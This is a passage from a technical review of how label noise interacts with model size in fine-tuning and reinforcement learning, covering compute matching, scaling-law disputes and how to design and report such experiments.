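| Total parameters | 124 million | 0.5 billion | 7 billion |
| Method | Full fine-tuning | Quantized, adapter rank 8 | Quantized, adapter rank 32 |
| Weights trained | 124 million | About 4 million | About 80 million |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| Batch size | 32 | 80 | 16 |
| Updates | About 940 | 375 | 1,875 |
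| Accuracy, clean labels | 91.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Accuracy, 40% flipped | 75.5% | 57.7% | 85.1% |
| Drop in points | 15.8 | 36.7 | 9.0 |

The results do not follow model size. Qwen2, the middle model, did worst, ending 12 points below the 70% it had scored without fine-tuning. It also lost more than GPT-2 at 20% and 30% noise. The paper nevertheless concludes that noise affected smaller models more in sentiment classification and translation. In sentiment classification, only comparisons with Llama-2, the largest model, fit that conclusion. Llama-2 lost less than Qwen2 at every noise rate, but less than GPT-2 only at 30% and 40%. The number of trained weights doesn't explain the order either, since GPT-2 had the most and came second.

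In question answering, the larger models' scores fell more. At 40% noise, the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, fell by 3.9 points for GPT-2, 18.3 for Qwen2 and 11.8 for Llama-2. GPT-2's score had less room to fall, because it was only 35.5 after clean training, compared with 68.0 for Qwen2 and 85.7 for Llama-2. As a share of the gain from clean fine-tuning, the losses were 14% for GPT-2, 68% for Qwen2 and 18% for Llama-2, so GPT-2 and Llama-2 were about equally robust on this measure. Llama-2 was also trained with ten times the learning rate and a quarter of the batch size of the other two.

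The models rank in yet another order on translation. GPT-2 lost 3.2 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, while Qwen2 lost 2.1 and Llama-2 lost 1.6. GPT-2's clean score was only 5.1, so it could barely translate, and noise removed almost two thirds of that score. It also trained for 30 epochs, against 3 for Qwen2 and 10 for Llama-2, so it had far more opportunity to memorize wrong translations.

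Random variation between runs is large enough to change the sentiment ranking. Three more Llama-2 runs at 40% noise, each with a different random seed, scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. Including the original 85.1%, the four runs average 72.9%, slightly below GPT-2's single result. Their standard deviation is about 31 points, so reducing the standard error of the average to 5 points would take nearly 40 runs. The question-answering results may have the same problem, since Llama-2 scored higher at 40% noise (73.9) than at 30% (52.2).

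The score of 27.2% is also well below the 50% expected from guessing, possibly because the model stopped producing valid labels. Untuned GPT-2 and Llama-2 scored 0.1% and 1.1% on the same task, which suggests that the scoring counts any output other than the expected word as wrong. Their untuned scores are therefore a poor measure of how well they could distinguish sentiment.

### What the adapter check rules out

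The fine-tuning method differed between models, so GPT-2 was also trained with an adapter to test the method's effect. With 40% of labels flipped, GPT-2 scored 73.9% with the adapter and 75.5% with full fine-tuning, a gap that chance alone could produce with 1,000 test reviews. GPT-2's sentiment result therefore probably did not depend heavily on updating all its weights.

A check on one small model and one task cannot establish the paper's conclusion that the choice of method does not confound its results. An adapter may limit memorization more in a model whose full set of weights could easily store every wrong label, and testing this would require full fine-tuning of Qwen2 and Llama-2. The paper itself cites Kim and colleagues (2024), who found that adapters and similar methods were generally more robust than full fine-tuning at noise rates of 20% to 60%. The check also does not control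 for the differences in quantization, adapter rank, learning rate, batch size, number of updates, architecture and pretraining.

The same appendix shows that the choice of which labels to corrupt had a larger effect. GPT-2's 75.5% came from flipping labels selected by influence, an estimate of how strongly each example affects a model. When the researchers flipped the same number of labels at random, GPT-2 scored 82.3%, 6.8 points higher. If they estimated influence separately for each model, the three models trained on different wrong labels.

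### Wrong answer keys in reinforcement learning

Wrong labels also affect a newer form of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model generates a group of solutions to each problem, and a program compares their final answers with an answer key. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else 0. In GRPO, the usual algorithm, solution i receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward in the group)/(standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

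Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Label noise here means wrong answers in the answer key.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wrong label misleads a model only if the model sometimes produces that wrong answer. The paper calls such labels active and other wrong labels inactive. If none of eight solutions matches the wrong label, every reward is 0, no solution has an advantage, and the model learns nothing from the problem. If one matches, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the matching solution gets an advantage of 2.6 and the others −0.4. The update then pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

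The same answer key can be noisier in practice for one model than for another. A model that gives a certain wrong answer with probability q gives it at least once in eight attempts with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁸, which is 8% when q is 0.01 and 83% when q is 0.2. If a larger model makes a mistake less often, a key containing that mistake is less likely to reinforce it in that model.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 800 math problems, half of them with wrong answer keys. With inactive noise, the average score on six math benchmarks rose by 11.3 points for the smaller model (from 24.8 to 36.1) and by 17.3 for the larger one (from 29.5 to 46.8). With active noise, where the wrong answers were ones the models could produce, the gains were 10.7 and 11.0, so the larger model's advantage nearly disappeared. Without clean controls for the two sizes, however,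 these gains can't be used to separate robustness from a greater ability to learn from 800 problems. The active wrong answers also came from each model's own mistakes during training, so the two sizes faced different errors.

### Tolerance by family and domain

Rahman and colleagues found that tolerance of wrong answer keys depended on the model family and the subject. They trained Qwen and Llama models on up to 2,048 problems in math, science or graph puzzles, and replaced a share of the keys with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Up to 30% noise, most results stayed close to those with correct keys. Qwen models still improved on math and science with up to 70% of the keys wrong. Llama models on those subjects, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, deteriorated at noise levels of 50% and above.

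Size explains little of this pattern. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B tolerated more noise on math than Llama-3.2-3B, which has twice as many parameters, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was less tolerant on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text. On math, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast at every noise rate, which suggests that it fitted wrong answers about as easily as correct ones. Differences in training confound the comparison. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that a given model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so the models differed in their training problems as well as their wrong answer keys. Unlike the Qwen models, the Llama models had also been trained to follow instructions beforehand.

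In a second experiment, Rahman and colleagues kept model size fixed to isolate the effect of earlier training. They trained one copy of the Llama-3.2-3B base model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and left the other unchanged. They then fine-tuned both versions on 43,500 math problems, with either full reasoning or just the final solution as the target, before starting reinforcement learning with 70% of the answer keys wrong. The version with both extra mathematical text and full reasoning did best. Without the extra text, neither kind of fine-tuning meaningfully improved benchmark results. Models with the same number of parameters can thus respond very differently to the same noise rate, so pretraining is a serious confound in any comparison across model families.

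Exposure to the test questions during pretraining can create a similar difference. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatically checked rewards. It reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a problem from the MATH-500 benchmark, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. In another of the studies, rewards unrelated to correctness raised the Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Most of that gain vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Researchers still disagree about how much of the effect comes from exposure and how much from the training algorithm or the model's existing abilities. A model can evidently improve on a familiar benchmark without learning much from the labels, so a comparison needs test problems that appeared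 after every model's pretraining ended.

### Labels that were not wrong

Some apparent robustness came from answer keys that were less noisy than reported. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 100% incorrect keys gave MATH-500 accuracy within 5% of training with correct ones. The "incorrect" keys were answers from the Qwen model that an automatic checker had marked wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined the dataset in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that eight keys in a first sample of 20 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key, and in other cases the checker had not recognized an equivalent form.

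Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to each problem, then compared the supposedly wrong keys with those lists using a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge. They removed 16.4% of the dataset and kept 12,769 problems. A mistake by GPT-5 Pro could cause them to discard a key that really was wrong, but that would only make the dataset smaller. In a final manual check of 100 examples, they found no errors by the judge.

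With the remaining keys, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after clean training, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two groups of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Any improvement over the untrained model was therefore poor evidence that it had learned mathematics from wrong answers. The earlier experiment had in effect tested a noise rate of at most about 84%, and the model could have learned from the correct keys in it. Average accuracy across the benchmarks also fell steadily as the true noise rate rose, by 1.5 points at 10% noise and 9.8 points at 100%.

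These wrong keys were unusually harmful to this model because they were its own mistakes. During training, it earned 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on the correct ones, since it already tended to give those answers. Another model might give them less often. Using one model's mistakes as the wrong labels for every size in a series therefore favors the sizes that make different mistakes.

Gupta and Joshi argue that the type of noise resolves much of the conflict between studies that found robustness and those that found harm. Suppose that a checker accepts a wrong solution with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ⁻, at random. The average learning signal then shrinks by the factor

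J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻,

so training should be slower but still move in the right direction while J is positive. When an experiment flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J equal to 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where J is 0.4. Two models of nearly the same size thus reacted in opposite ways, and the formula contains nothing that could explain why.

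Natural errors also harm larger models. Zhu and Kang corrected 600 training examples for translating questions into database queries, and found that 62% of them contained annotation errors. They tested five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, and accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower for all five after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. Because these models come from different families, the results don't show how the harm changes with size.

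### Students trained on a weaker model's errors

An influential experiment from 2023 used a more uniform set of models. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small language model on correct labels and used its predictions on other examples to train students of several sizes. All the models had the same general architecture and pretraining dataset as GPT-4, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The researchers measured how much of the gap between supervisor and clean control each student closed:

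performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor)/(clean control − supervisor).

The students usually outperformed their supervisors, but the effect of size depended on the task.

| Task | Training length | Stopping rule | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 text classification tasks | Up to 2 epochs | Best accuracy on the supervisor's validation labels | Recovered a larger share of the gap |
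| Chess puzzles | 5 epochs | None | Recovered a smaller share |
| Predicting human preferences between chatbot answers | 1 epoch | None | Share stayed low, usually around 10% |

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors in all three settings. They still overfit, even within the first epoch on the preference task. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of that epoch. A supervisor's mistakes follow patterns, so a student can learn them from new examples without memorizing individual labels.

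The stopping rule therefore affected students of different sizes differently. On the classification tasks, stopping at the best accuracy on correct labels gave a recovered share 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping based on the supervisor's labels. A team without correct labels can't use that rule, but it shows how much the reported size effect can depend on the checkpoint. Burns and colleagues also tuned their methods only on smaller models, so the settings may not have suited the largest ones.

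Burns and colleagues also compared the effects of predictable and random errors. They trained linear classifiers, the students, on a language model's internal representations, and arranged the features so that each student could copy its supervisor exactly. The students barely improved on their supervisors. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' errors with the same number of random label flips, the students became much more accurate than their labels. A size comparison under random noise may therefore not predict how large models respond to errors they can imitate.

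The recovered share can also rank models differently from accuracy. In an image experiment, an older network with 56.6% ImageNet accuracy supplied the training labels for classifiers built on two pretrained networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The transformer classifier was more accurate than the ResNet-50 classifier (64.2% against 60.7%) but recovered less of its gap (42% against 58%), because its clean control was much better. The ResNet-50 classifier also trained for longer, 20 epochs against 5.

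Later work has questioned whether these results should be described in terms of size. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) found that a simpler model could learn better representations than a more complex one when pretraining data was scarce, and argued that representation quality should determine which model counts as strong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposed looking at complementary knowledge, since a student can correct its supervisor's mistakes on points that only the student knows. On training length, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proved that with abundant data, a student that stops early can fit all the correctly labeled examples and generalize beyond its supervisor, but the proof gives no guarantee for a student trained to convergence.

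### Model families with shared training data

A comparison is fairer when the models differ in size but were pretrained on the same data in the same order. The Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, was built for this kind of study. It ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and every size was trained on about 300 billion tokens of the same text in the same order. Each size therefore had the same exposure to any test questions in the data. Burns and colleagues' models also shared a dataset, but Pythia's weights and data are public, so other researchers can repeat and extend an experiment.

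Pythia models differ in more than size. The smallest trained on about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the largest on about 25, so they were at very different stages of learning from the text. Width, depth and some pretraining settings also change together across the family. Larger language models can reproduce far more of the text they have seen repeatedly, so models with equal exposure to a test question may not have memorized it equally well. Fine-tuning adds further confounds. In TRAP's experiments with Pythia, the ranking of sizes by memorization depended on the learning rate.

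A larger Pythia model also generally knows more after reading the same text, which is an effect of size and not a confound. To test whether size also helps in some other way, researchers could use the checkpoints that EleutherAI saved throughout pretraining. They would pick an earlier checkpoint of a large model that needs as many clean labels as the finished small model to reach a given accuracy, then fine-tune both on identical noisy labels. If the large model is no longer more robust than the small one, prior knowledge probably explains the finished large model's advantage. The match is imperfect because the earlier checkpoint has seen less text and was saved when the learning rate was still high.

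A single family also covers only one mixture of pretraining data. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, extra mathematical text changed how a model of fixed size responded to noise, so a trend across Pythia sizes might not hold for a family with different pretraining. Pythia is also old and weak by the standards of 2026, and its smaller models may perform near chance on tasks that current ones solve easily. Repeating the comparison in a second family whose models all share the same training data would show whether the trend depends on Pythia's training text.

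## Compute budgets and matched designs

All Pythia models trained on the same amount of text, but the largest needed roughly 170 times as much computation as the smallest. Giving the smallest model the same computation as the largest would have meant training it on roughly 170 times as much text. Researchers can't hold everything equal across sizes, so they have to choose what to match. With noisy labels, this choice can determine which size looks more robust.

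### Counting compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, usually given in FLOPs (floating-point operations). For a language model with N parameters that processes D tokens, it is approximately

C ≈ 6ND.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues derived the factor of 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Computing the model's output takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, or 2N operations. Computing the gradient takes about twice as many, or 4N, which brings the total to about 6N per token. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore uses about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Repeated tokens count each time, so a second pass over the same text doubles the compute.

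*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) gives C ≈ kNT for other architectures, where T is the number of examples processed, including repeats, and k depends on the architecture. In a fully connected network, each weight acts once per image, so k is again about 6. A convolutional layer applies each weight at many positions, so a layer that covers a 32 × 32 grid has k = 6 × 1,024 = 6,144. Widening all the layers leaves k almost unchanged, so compute per image still grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Between architectures, k can differ by a factor of hundreds, so a fair budget requires counting operations layer by layer.

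Whether tuning runs should count toward the compute budget depends on the question. A team choosing a model to fit its budget should include them, because it has to run the search too. A researcher studying how size affects robustness under good settings can leave them out of the matched budget but should still report them, because they can use as much compute as the experiment. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) used 2.04 × 10²⁰ operations for tuning and 1.54 × 10²⁰ for each of the two experiments that relied on the tuned settings. In hindsight, they could have found similar settings with 7% of the tuning compute by searching only on models with up to 57 million parameters.

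An "equal tuning budget" is also ambiguous. If a large model uses four times as much compute per run as a small one, giving both the same tuning compute allows the large one only a quarter as many trials.

### Fewer epochs for the larger model

On a fixed dataset of n examples, a compute budget of C allows C/(kNn) epochs, where N is the number of parameters and k is the compute per parameter per example. A network with four times as many parameters therefore gets a quarter as many epochs. Networks usually fit wrong labels late in training, so the larger network may look robust only because its training stopped before it memorized them.

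Equal compute doesn't always delay memorization in the larger model, because larger networks also memorize in fewer epochs. According to the formula for random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, doubling the size of a small transformer cuts the epochs it needs by two thirds if the labels take up 20% of the smaller model's capacity. Each epoch takes twice as much compute, so the larger model memorizes with a third less compute overall. If the labels take up only 5%, the larger model needs about three quarters as many epochs, and therefore about 50% more compute. The two models need the same compute when the labels take up 12.5%. Equal compute therefore delays memorization in the larger model mainly when both models have plenty of spare capacity.

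Bryant and Liu's formula for the loss separates the number of unique examples, D, from the number processed, T:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ.

E is the lowest achievable loss and L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The three terms of h represent too few parameters, too little training, and too many parameters for the unique data. On a fixed dataset with equal compute, enlarging the model reduces T and raises the last two terms. The formula predicts a best model size for each dataset even when compute is unlimited. For MNIST's 60,000 images, that size was around 250,000 parameters. Bryant and Liu added no label noise and used each run's lowest validation loss, so their formula does not include damage from late memorization.

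### The dispute over the best model size

Research on language models without added label noise shows how much compute accounting and training settings can distort a comparison of sizes. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that the model size with the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, C, grew as C^0.73. With ten times as much compute, the best model was about 5.5 times as large and trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found an exponent of about 0.50, which means model size and the amount of text should each grow about 3.2-fold for the same increase in compute.

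Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models. In one of their methods, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of different sizes with each, and fitted a parabola for each budget to find the size with the lowest loss. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, but outperformed it on a wide range of tasks.

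They suspected that the disagreement came from the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for all their models, so the losses they recorded partway through training were higher than they would have been in shorter runs with schedules matched to their length. Porian and colleagues tested this explanation by reproducing the earlier experiment with models of 5 to 901 million parameters and correcting it step by step.

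| Setup, with corrections added in turn | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Compute of the output layer included | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Settings tuned for each size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The reproduction starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had adjusted their result for batch size. Their unadjusted exponent was 0.88.

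Matching the decay lowered the loss but barely changed the exponent. Three other problems affected the exponent more. Leaving out the output layer understated compute by about 10% for the largest models and 90% for the smallest. The warmup, a phase in which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted so long that some small models should have finished training before it ended. The shared batch size was so large that the best small models trained for only a few hundred updates.

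The effect of each correction depends on the order in which they are applied. When Porian and colleagues tuned the settings but left the other two problems in place, the exponent on RefinedWeb fell by 0.12, to 0.72. When tuning came last, together with removing the decay, the exponent fell by only 0.07. Similar mistakes could distort a study of label noise. For example, a warmup that is too long would delay both learning and memorization in small networks, so they could look less accurate and more resistant to noise than they are.

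Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed most of the gap to Kaplan and colleagues' decision to leave out the embedding parameters, which represent tokens as vectors and make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Using the same learning rate for all sizes raised the exponent from 0.49 to 0.58. Porian and colleagues used about a thousand times as much compute, and their results leave a larger role for warmup and tuning. Both studies support an exponent near 0.50.

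Researchers have since revised parts of Hoffmann and colleagues' analysis too. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) questions the confidence intervals of one of their three methods, and refitting partly reconstructed data moved that method's exponent from 0.46 to 0.51. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that fitting parabolas gives a biased estimate of the best size even on artificial data without random error. For published Llama 3 results, the bias implied too small a model, at a cost equivalent to 6.5% of the training compute. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, changed the formula itself to

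L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

With k = 1, this is Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, in which size and data contribute separately. Letting k vary reduced the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in most of the tests.

### One set of results, several verdicts

The same choices arise with noisy labels, where the number of epochs also matters. In this invented example, two networks train on the same images with 20% wrong labels. An epoch takes one unit of compute for the small network and four for the large one. Each row represents completed training runs, with the learning-rate schedule set to match their length.

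| Epochs (invented numbers) | Small: compute | Small: test accuracy | Small: wrong labels fitted | Large: compute | Large: test accuracy | Large: wrong labels fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 70% | 2% | 40 | 82% | 10% |
| 40 | 40 | 80% | 10% | 160 | 75% | 70% |
| 160 | 160 | 74% | 60% | 640 | 79% | 100% |

With correct labels, the best accuracy is 84% for the small network and 88% for the large one.

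### Equal epochs or equal updates

An epoch-matched comparison shows how size affects accuracy when each network sees each label equally often. In the example, the large network is 12 points better after 10 epochs, 5 points worse after 40 and 5 points better after 160. The comparison does not control for compute or the degree of memorization, so its result misleads when a paper tests one training length and generalizes from it. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) reports that even networks trained with mean absolute error, a loss that should be robust to label noise in theory, eventually fitted wrong labels on MNIST when training continued.

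A step-matched comparison gives every size the same number of weight updates. If the dataset and batch size are also the same, this is identical to matching epochs. The two designs differ when a team uses smaller batches for a large network because of limited memory. Suppose the results above came from batches of 128 for the small network and 32 for the large one. Ten epochs of the large network would then contain as many updates as 40 epochs of the small one, and the large network would win by 82% to 80%.

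But by then the small network would have processed four times as many images. The batch size could also affect the result directly, since Rolnick and colleagues found that training with larger batches was more robust. The learning rate matters too. In *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, raising or lowering a constant learning rate alone could make training with ordinary cross-entropy robust on MNIST. Step matching is most useful when batch sizes are equal and the number of examples varies, as in Khan and Misri's equal-update control, or when one method trains longer than another, as in Jin and colleagues' equal-length dense runs.

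### Equal compute

A compute-matched comparison trains every model size with the same number of operations, so it helps in choosing which size to train on a fixed budget. With a budget of 40 units, the small network trains for 40 epochs and reaches 80%, while the large one trains for 10 and reaches 82%. With 160 units, the large network leads 75% to 74%.

The large network leads at 40 units because that budget ends its training after 10 epochs, when it has fitted only 10% of the wrong labels. After 40 epochs it would have fitted 70% and fallen behind. Training the large network for 10 epochs is therefore a good choice for this budget, but the result doesn't show that large networks resist label noise. The conclusion also depends on whether the budget grows with the noise. In Peng and Jin's ImageNet experiment, accuracy rose slightly with 50% wrong labels when they extended the training and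 fell slightly when they did not.

If dataset size can vary along with model size, equal compute does not determine how many unique examples each model sees. Yang found with GPT-2 that, at equal compute, longer training on less data was better in some settings and shorter training on more data was better in others. A compute-matched study therefore has to report how it divided the budget between new and repeated examples.

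In single-pass training, equal compute can make the larger model look less robust, because it sees fewer examples. Suppose two-class labels flip with probability η, so that D examples are worth D(1 − 2η)² correct ones, as in Subramanyam and colleagues' rule. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the noise raises the loss by

(B/D^β) × [(1 − 2η)^(−2β) − 1].

At equal compute, the amount of training data D is proportional to 1/N, where N is model size, so the increase in loss from label noise is proportional to N^β. With β = 0.37, from the refitted Hoffmann data, the increase is 1.66 times as large for a model four times the size, even though the noise reduces the effective data by the same proportion for both models.

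The same formula implies that, at fixed compute, the best model is smaller when labels are noisy. Noise multiplies the best size by (1 − 2η)^(2β/(α + β)), which is about 1 − 2η when α and β are similar. With 20% of labels flipped, the best model is about 40% smaller and trains on about 1.7 times as many examples. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) finds a shift in the same direction for degraded or compressed data. A team that chooses its model size from experiments on clean labels may therefore choose one that is too large for noisy labels.

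### Equal memorization

A fit-matched comparison evaluates each network when it has fitted the same share of the wrong labels in the training set. The experimenter tracks this share and selects or interpolates the matching points. This design tests whether size still matters when networks have memorized the same amount. When both networks have fitted 10% of the wrong labels, the large one scores 82% and the small one 80%. At 60%, the small network scores 74%, and linear interpolation between the large network's results at 10% and 70% gives about 76%. The large network is therefore about 2 points better at both levels.

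If size affects accuracy through the speed of fitting, fit-matching removes that part of its effect. After 40 epochs, the large network is 5 points worse than the small one. This difference has two parts:

−5 = (82 − 80) + (75 − 82) = 2 − 7.

At equal memorization, the large network is 2 points better than the small one, but it then loses 7 points as it goes from fitting 10% of the wrong labels to 70%. A team that must train for 40 epochs will therefore find the large network 5 points worse. The fit-matched result doesn't show this disadvantage, but it helps explain it by suggesting that fast memorization is the cause.

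Even this division is approximate, because the networks also differ in training length, which can affect accuracy in other ways. The small network needed 40 epochs to fit 10% of the wrong labels, while the large one needed 10. Matching is impossible if one network never reaches the chosen share. In the example, the networks can't be compared at 100% because the small one stops at 60%.

Training loss is easier to match because every training program records it, but it combines the loss on correct and wrong labels. One network can reach a given loss by being very confident about correct labels, and another by fitting more wrong ones. Measuring the share of wrong labels fitted avoids this problem, provided the researcher subtracts chance matches. Matching effective model complexity (EMC) takes more work and removes part of the robustness being compared.

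### Best result after tuning

In the last design, researchers search for good settings at each size, including the number of epochs, and compare the best results. This shows what each size can achieve with careful training. If the table contains all the settings tried, the large network scores 82% and the small one 80%. The design does not control for compute, training length or memorization. The comparison is misleading if one size gets a better search, or if the validation labels share the training set's systematic errors.

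Comparing each network with its clean control reverses the conclusion and makes the small network look more robust. Noise lowers the small network's best accuracy by 4 points, from 84% to 80%, and the large network's by 6 points, from 88% to 82%. The ratio of noisy to clean error rates is also lower for the small network, at 1.25 against 1.5.

Each clean control has to follow the same design as its noisy run. After 160 epochs with noisy labels, the small network's accuracy is 10 points below its best clean accuracy and the large network's is 9 points below, which makes the large one look more robust. But some of that loss might have occurred with correct labels too, and measuring how much would require clean runs of 160 epochs.

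### A full experiment

A study that trains enough combinations can apply all of these designs to one set of results. The following grid would work for a ten-class image task such as CIFAR-10.

| Factor | Values | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Six widths of one architecture, each double the last | Two or three widths could miss a peak in test error |
| Noise rate | 0%, 10%, 20% and 40% | 0% is the clean control |
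| Unique examples | 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 | Separates absolute size from size relative to the data |
| Training length | 10, 40, 160 and 640 epochs | Includes stages before and after memorization |
| Random seeds | Five per combination | Shows how much results vary by chance |

The grid has 6 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 360 combinations before counting training lengths, or 1,440 with a separate run for each length. In most of their experiments, Bryant and Liu used less compute by keeping the learning rate constant for most of a long run and branching off short phases in which it fell to its final value. Each branch gave a finished result for one training length. Because doubling the width roughly quadruples the compute needed, the largest of the six widths would still account for three quarters of the training compute.

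Models of all sizes should train on the same wrong labels, fixed before training starts. Khan and Misri drew one random number for each example and replaced the label if the number fell below the noise rate. Labels that are wrong at 10% noise are therefore also wrong at 20%, which reduces random differences between noise rates. A new draw for each seed would show whether the results depend on which labels are wrong.

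Each model size gets the same number of tuning trials at each noise rate, over search ranges wide enough to include its best learning rate and weight decay. The team then trains the final models with new seeds. Repeating part of the grid with a fixed training recipe would show how much of the size effect depends on tuning.

### Testing the interaction between size and noise

The question of whether size changes the harm from noise is a question about an interaction. For two sizes, the interaction is

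(large, noisy − large, clean) − (small, noisy − small, clean).

With the best results in the example, this is (82 − 88) − (80 − 84) = −2 points. A significant difference between the noisy accuracies alone would not be enough to answer the question, because the large network was already better with clean labels.

The interaction combines four averages, so it is less certain than any of them. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of s and each average comes from m independent runs, the interaction's standard error is 2s/√m. With s = 1 point and five runs, the standard error is 0.9 points, so an interaction of −2 points is just over twice the standard error in size. In Khan and Misri's experiment, the standard deviation on a fifth of the data was 1.6 points, estimated from two seeds. With that much variation, each average would need 11 runs to bring the interaction's standard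 error below 1 point.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) includes a size comparison that initially used too few seeds and reversed after further runs. The study trained Qwen3 models to write Python programs, using unit tests to compute the reward. At 40% noise, each group of solutions had a 40% chance of having all its test results flipped. At first, the 4-billion-parameter model reached a best average reward of 0.804 and the 8-billion model 0.769. The further runs raised the larger model's average to about 0.817, which put it ahead. The original gap of 0.035 was no larger than the standard deviation among the larger model's four runs. Opportunities to select a best checkpoint were also unequal between the two models, and Plesner and colleagues drew no conclusion about size.

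For the full grid, a simple regression would be

accuracy = a + b log N + cp + dp log N,

where p is the noise rate and d measures the interaction. A separate d for each dataset size and training length shows whether the answer depends on them. Because test error can peak at intermediate sizes, the team should also estimate the effect of noise separately for each width instead of relying on a straight line. It should choose the scale in advance as well, because an interaction in accuracy can disappear or reverse in error ratios.

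An interaction can also arise because larger models benefit more from data. Videau and colleagues examined a public grid of 404 combinations of model size and data. If size and data contributed additively to the loss, extra data would help equally at every size, and the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D would be zero. It was nonzero across the grid and mostly negative, so extra data usually helped larger models more. Label noise that only reduces the effective amount of data should then harm larger models more, even if they handle wrong labels as well as smaller models do.

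The team can check this because the grid includes different dataset sizes. For each width, they interpolate between the clean runs to find how many correct examples give the same accuracy as the noisy dataset. If 50,000 noisy labels match 20,000 correct ones at every width, the noise acts like a loss of data. If they match 20,000 for a small network but only 12,000 for a large one, the noise does some additional harm that depends on size.

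### What a cheaper study should keep

A team with less compute can drop two of the noise rates and two of the dataset sizes. It should keep the clean controls, several seeds, and separate measurements on correctly labeled and mislabeled training examples. It also needs at least three or four widths, and runs long enough to determine whether the smallest network can memorize its training data. A short learning-rate search at the smallest and largest widths would catch the worst tuning errors. If compute is still short, removing the largest width saves the most, but the team can then draw no conclusions about that size.

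Videau and colleagues reduced the compute needed for their grid of language models about tenfold by training only the smallest models on large amounts of data and larger models only on small amounts. On one grid, the average error in predicting the loss of larger models rose from 0.47% to 0.89%, still lower than the 1.48% error of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula on the full grid.

This approach relies on a smooth formula, but label noise can produce peaks and second descents. It also leaves out large models trained for a long time, where a second descent or final ascent might appear. A label-noise study that borrows the method should add at least one long run of its largest model, with a clean-label control. Training every size with the same ratio of data to parameters would be worse. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), formulas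 fitted to such runs predicted the loss at other ratios poorly. On average, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula explained 78% of the variation at those ratios, and Kaplan and colleagues' formula explained 50%.

### What a paper must report

If a paper reports enough detail, readers can match the results differently from the original study. In the invented example, if a paper reported only the 80% and 75% results after 40 epochs, readers could not work out how the models compare under any other matching.

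| Information to report | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Total parameters, and operations per example | Recalculate the compute |
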